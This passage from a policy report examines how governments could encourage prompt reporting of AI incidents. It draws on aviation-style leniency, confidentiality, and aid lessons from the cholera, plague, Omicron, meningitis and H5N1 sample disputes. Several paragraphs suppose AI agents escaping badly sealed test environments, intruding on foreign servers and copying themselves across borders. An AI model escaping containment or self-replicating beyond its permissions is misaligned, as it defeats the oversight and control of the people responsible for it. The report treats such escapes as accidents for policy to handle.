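*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest American proposal modelled partly on ASRS. It proposes that Congress create a voluntary reporting hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not punish companies. Developers, researchers and members of the public could report harm, near misses or newly discovered dangerous capabilities, and reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share anonymous versions of their reports would get fuller or earlier access to everyone else's. Employees would have legal protection against retaliation. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

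*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would protect researchers from legal action for testing a model for flaws, provided they meet set conditions. This avoids the main objection to leniency, that it protects people who caused the danger. But outside evaluators can report only what a model does when they test it, and would not see an accident inside the company.

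Safe harbours for developers are harder to justify, because they can shield negligence. A company that repeatedly ran agents in badly sealed test environments could report each escape and never pay for the damage. Accountability can also improve safety by itself. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Wei and Heim suggest that a regulator wanting both candour and accountability may need two systems, since fear of fines would deter people from reporting to a combined one.

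The limits on the aviation waiver partly address this objection. A similar rule for AI could cover a company's first unintentional incident, and withdraw protection if the company ignored an earlier warning or failed to fix the cause. It could waive a fine without cancelling the victim's right to compensation. It could also protect only the report, so that prosecutors could still use evidence they found elsewhere. Each limit gives companies another reason to stay silent, but a company that has just had its first serious accident would still gain something by reporting it.

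Confidentiality can also harm the public. If OpenAI had told a confidential American hub about the Medicare breach on 12 August, Australians might never have heard of it, and Services Australia would have kept running a vulnerable portal unless the hub had passed on a warning. NASA's practice of quickly forwarding urgent hazards without names would have alerted Services Australia, but it would not have informed the public. California's AI law exempts incident reports from public records requests but requires state officials to publish anonymous totals each year from 2027. Voters could use the totals to see whether incidents were becoming more common, but not which company to avoid. Publishing the full reports on a fixed date, perhaps a year later, would protect a company while it repaired the fault and still let outsiders judge its conduct.

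### What one government can promise another

A government can bind itself by law to go easy on a company. Its promises to a rival state are much weaker:

| Cost of reporting | When a company tells its own government | When a government tells a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and prosecution | The law can waive them | No prosecutor has authority over both states, so there is nothing to waive |
| Bad publicity | Officials can keep the report secret | The rival can promise secrecy, then leak the report in a quarrel |
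| Claims by foreign victims | The company's government cannot waive them | The rival could limit them, at its own citizens' expense |
| Export controls | Rarely at stake | The rival can promise restraint, but a later leader may not keep to it |
| Lost ground in the race | Officials can withhold details from competitors | The competitor is the one reading the report |

The row on foreign victims also applies to companies. An American waiver would not have stopped the Australian police from investigating OpenAI, so a developer whose agent harms people in another country would need leniency from at least two governments.

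The United States and China could still agree on a narrow form of protection. Each might promise not to cite a prompt incident report as grounds for new export controls, while remaining free to impose them for other reasons. Neither could prove that the other had kept this promise, since officials can always give another reason for the controls. But a government that broke it openly would probably receive no more reports, and both countries may expect to need each other's warnings again.

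A neutral technical office could take NASA's role between governments. Each government would send it incident reports, and the office would remove the names and warn whoever was exposed. This could work well for a flaw in common software, because a hospital can fix the flaw without knowing which country's agent found it. It would fail when a government wants to explain that an intrusion was an accident, because the victim's government needs to know who sent the message before deciding whether to believe it.

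## Aid and compensation for early warning

Leniency and confidentiality reduce what a government loses by reporting an accident. Other states can also reward reporting by sending help or compensating the government for its losses, but they have often punished countries that gave prompt warning.

### Peru, India and South Africa

When Peru reported cholera in early 1991, Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned its perishable food. Argentina banned its fish and suspended a football match. The European Community stopped buying Peruvian fish within two weeks and then banned all imports from the country. Cash and Narasimhan's *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* puts Peru's lost trade that year at more than $770 million and its lost tourism at $150 million, a higher total than some other estimates. In April, WHO pointed out that nobody had documented a cholera outbreak caused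 by imported food, but many of the bans continued.

India warned the world even earlier in its outbreak. On 20 September 1994, a hospital in the city of Surat admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Their samples contained bacteria that resembled plague. Officials declared an outbreak at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. Bangladesh and three Gulf states stopped importing Indian food, Italy embargoed all Indian goods, and several countries stopped flights, although WHO had asked for no restrictions. Most estimates put India's losses above $2 billion.

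India had reported 876 cases of plague, using a definition so broad that it included many people with other illnesses. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat, but an Indian institute later reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Early warnings will often be exaggerated, so a government that expects to bear the resulting losses has good reason to wait for laboratory results.

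The experiences of Peru and India helped prompt the revision of the International Health Regulations that began in 1995, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. The revision was meant to make affected countries report more and other countries restrict less. The revised rules had been in force for 14 years when South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and many countries banned travel from southern Africa anyway. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" (DIRCO, *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, 2021).

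According to a South African Government statement, the cancelled bookings were worth more than 1 billion rand (about €55 million), and European Union states lifted their ban only after the peak of the tourist season. International arrivals fell by 33% between November and December, according to Tourism Update's *December’s tourism numbers hit by Omicron*, though fear of the variant probably kept some visitors away too. *The End of the Beginning?* reports that southern African patients were often the last to receive the Omicron-adapted vaccines that companies had developed with the region's data.

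Governments that imposed the bans were not necessarily trying to punish anyone, but South Africa's hotels lost the same bookings whatever the motive. Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022), in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, accept that some countries had used travel restrictions to slow the arrival of COVID-19. The regulations allow such measures if they rest on scientific principles and no reasonable alternative would restrict travel less. A few days' closure against an unknown variant might meet those conditions. But Britain kept its ban until 15 December, by which time Omicron was already the dominant strain there, according to *Omicron*, an article on the variant's discovery.

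### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

Cash and Narasimhan predicted that countries watching India would become more reluctant to report. The best evidence that rewards and penalties change reporting comes from a study by Laxminarayan and colleagues of African countries' reports of bacterial meningitis to WHO between 1966 and 2002. During that period, the penalties for reporting first increased, and then reporting began to bring a reward.

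After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated against the disease. The vaccine cost $55, more than many African pilgrims could afford, and officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

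After a large meningitis epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, WHO formed an international group to supply subsidised vaccine. To get it, a country had to report weekly case counts showing that the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each of 54 countries reported any cases in each year from 1980 to 2002, and measured how the share of countries reporting changed from year to year. They left out 1988 and 1996, when the policies changed, and used measles reports to check for changes that affected all disease reporting:

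| Period | Yearly change in the share of countries reporting meningitis, relative to 1980–1987 | The same, after comparison with measles |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1995, vaccination rules for pilgrims | Down 5.0 percentage points | Down 3.4 points |
| 1997–2002, vaccine for countries that report | Up 6.2 points | Up 6.6 points |

These changes amount to roughly three countries a year. The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall, which is only marginally significant after accounting for measles.

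Most of the change in reporting came from countries with little meningitis. Between 1966 and 1979, the 21 countries of Africa's "meningitis belt" had averaged more than four times as many reported cases as the other countries. Few of them stopped reporting after 1988, perhaps because the Saudi authorities would not have believed that they had no cases. Outside the belt, a claim of no cases was believable, and the number of countries reporting fell sharply. It rose sharply again once countries could receive vaccine by reporting cases.

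One rival explanation is that vaccinating the pilgrims prevented outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues respond that reports should then have fallen in the worst-affected countries too, and that the vaccine supplied after 1996 should have reduced reports, but reports increased. Their response is weaker for countries that had few cases, most of them caused by returning pilgrims, because vaccinating the pilgrims could have reduced those cases to zero.

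Another problem is that the number of countries reporting peaked in 1987, the year of the Hajj outbreak, and might have fallen afterwards under any rules. The measles comparison cannot correct for this, because measles did not follow the same epidemic pattern. The analysis gave similar results when repeated with two-year changes, which makes a brief epidemic a less likely explanation.

WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when it began supplying vaccine. Better procedures should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues still caution that this kind of study cannot prove causality. Their data also show only whether a country reported in a given year, so a government that waited four months would look the same as one that reported the next day.

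### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia withheld virus samples to bargain for vaccines. Laboratories need samples of new influenza viruses to track how they change and to make vaccines, and for decades countries had sent samples to a WHO network without asking for anything in return. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had many cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending them. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and others had sought patents on modified viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied the originals. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) describes Indonesia's complaint that poor countries provided viruses for free and then could not afford the products made from them.

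The revised health regulations, which took effect only in June 2007, did not settle the dispute. They require states to share "public health information". The United States said that this included virus samples, but the regulations never mention samples, so Indonesia could argue that it did not. Indonesia's joint statement with WHO in February 2007 also failed to end the standoff, as did $18 million from the United States and Japan to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and store vaccine. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the underlying dispute continued.

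In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries that share viruses receive vaccines, antiviral drugs and help making vaccines locally. Malik Peiris, a virologist interviewed in *One world, one health*, says the framework has not fully solved the problem and covers only influenza, "but it's a start".

Bargaining over each outbreak separately takes time. In 2016, Brazilian laws on sharing biological material slowed foreign researchers' access to samples of the Zika virus. When Zika spread to Puerto Rico, American researchers could collect their own samples, and Brazil had nothing left to bargain with, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

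### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange beyond influenza. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices, according to the text quoted in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a critic of the agreement.

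None of this is in force, because the agreement cannot open for signature until states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. African states and the European Union have each proposed a system with binding contracts. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that negotiators disagree about whether the annex should contain the full contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

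WHO member states also disagree about who may use genetic sequences anonymously. Developed countries favour anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. But if nobody records which company used a sequence, the country that supplied it cannot show who owes it vaccine. In September, member states were still negotiating even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

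A ninth round of talks on the WHO pandemic agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November without a final text. Negotiators reported significant progress and planned three more rounds between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that they still aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May.

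### What makes an offer of help work

Help can't influence a government's decision to report unless the government expects it beforehand. Under the meningitis programme, a health minister could work out in advance what help a report might bring. Peru and India had no such assurance of help with their economic losses. Help given after the event encourages the next country to report only if that country expects the same treatment.

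Help also has to arrive in time to be useful. Peru sought compensation for its lost exports through the international trade system, but trade disputes can take years. Cash and Narasimhan proposed that the World Trade Organization, on WHO's advice, run a standing fund for countries that suffer economic losses from an outbreak. Such a fund could pay sooner if states agreed on the rules and contributed the money beforehand.

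The fund would only need to cover the part of the loss that medical help does not offset. If sanctions would cost a country 4 units and medical help is worth 3, a payment of just over 1 is enough. But if the country's officials think there is only a 50% chance that the fund will pay, the payment has to be just over 2. Losses as large as India's would still exhaust a small fund quickly, so limiting sanctions may be cheaper than compensating countries for them.

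Restraint in imposing sanctions has to be selective. Malani and Laxminarayan argue in Resources that aid and financial transfers would encourage reporting but that limiting sanctions would not, especially sanctions based on fear of an undetected outbreak. Countries that stay silent would have less reason to report if they were protected from such sanctions. This objection is weaker against a rule that protects only countries that have reported promptly, because that rule increases the advantage of reporting over silence. Malani and Laxminarayan also suggest making sanctions proportional to the size of the outbreak when it is reported, so that a country gains by reporting ten cases before they become a thousand.

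WHO has no power to enforce such a rule. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed border measures against COVID-19, according to *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*. Cash and Narasimhan describe an earlier recommendation that WHO be able to forbid extreme measures until a panel of experts had approved them, but they doubt that states would accept its authority.

### What states could offer after an AI incident

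These proposals concern disease. *Message Incoming* proposes a modest reward for AI companies in the form of fuller access to one another's reports. But the offers between governments described here are extrapolations from the disease cases, not published plans.

Forensic help may be the closest equivalent to medical aid. A developer can read its own logs but not those on the foreign servers its agent entered. Governments could promise in advance to preserve those logs and share the relevant parts with any state that reports within a day. The reporting state would learn where the agent had gone and whether an intruder was directing it. Sharing the logs would reveal something about the victim's defences, so a neutral team might have to examine them.

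Fixes for software flaws would be a weaker reward for reporting than vaccines. A vaccine dose goes to one country, but the maker of a program normally sends a fix to every user, including those in countries that hid their own incidents. States could instead reward reporting with early access to the fix, or with engineers to install it in hospitals and power stations.

Replacement computing capacity would directly address the fear of falling behind. If a developer had to shut down a data centre for two weeks to search for copies of an agent, allied governments could lend it chips elsewhere so that it could continue its other work and lose less ground to competitors. The United States is unlikely to make that offer to China while it is tightening controls on China's access to the same chips.

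A promise not to respond to a timely warning with new export controls would cost no public money but would be hard to verify. The United States and China could make it more credible by agreeing beforehand that neither would announce new controls on the other's AI industry for 30 days after a report, except for reasons already under discussion.

Countries that share evidence of AI incidents could also end up with a complaint like Indonesia's. If a country handed over the logs of an attack, a foreign company might use them to build a security product that the country's hospitals could not afford. States could agree in advance that whoever supplies such evidence gets the resulting defences free or at cost.

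### Moral hazard and the needs of leading AI states

Generous aid can make accidents more likely. Resources compares aid for controlling outbreaks to bank bailouts, because a country that expects aid has less reason to prevent an outbreak. Suppose better containment costs an AI developer 2 and reduces the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. If an accident would cost the developer 15, containment saves it 3 on average and is worth buying. If aid would cover 8 of the 15, containment saves the developer only 1.4, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

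Compensation weakens the incentive to prevent accidents less if it covers only the sanctions that follow a report. If an accident costs a developer 15 and reporting it adds 4, a fund that repays only the 4 leaves the developer bearing the original 15, so it still buys containment. Payments could also attract false or exaggerated claims, so a fund would need evidence, just as the meningitis programme required weekly case counts. The fund could pay a small part at once and the rest after verification, which would protect countries that, like India, report before they are sure.

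Smaller countries would probably value technical help most. They may have few specialists who can reconstruct what an AI agent did, and some would struggle to secure thousands of vulnerable systems quickly. The United States and China have their own engineers and chips, and each would suspect a rival's forensic team of spying. Money would hardly affect their decisions either, because they most fear falling behind in the AI race.

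Even so, the United States and China depend on each other to shut down AI agents that spread across their borders. If an American agent copied itself onto servers in China, engineers in California could not lawfully seize those machines or order their owners to switch them off. Chinese authorities could do so within hours. If they promised to act on any American warning without first asking who was to blame, Washington would have a practical reason to warn them.
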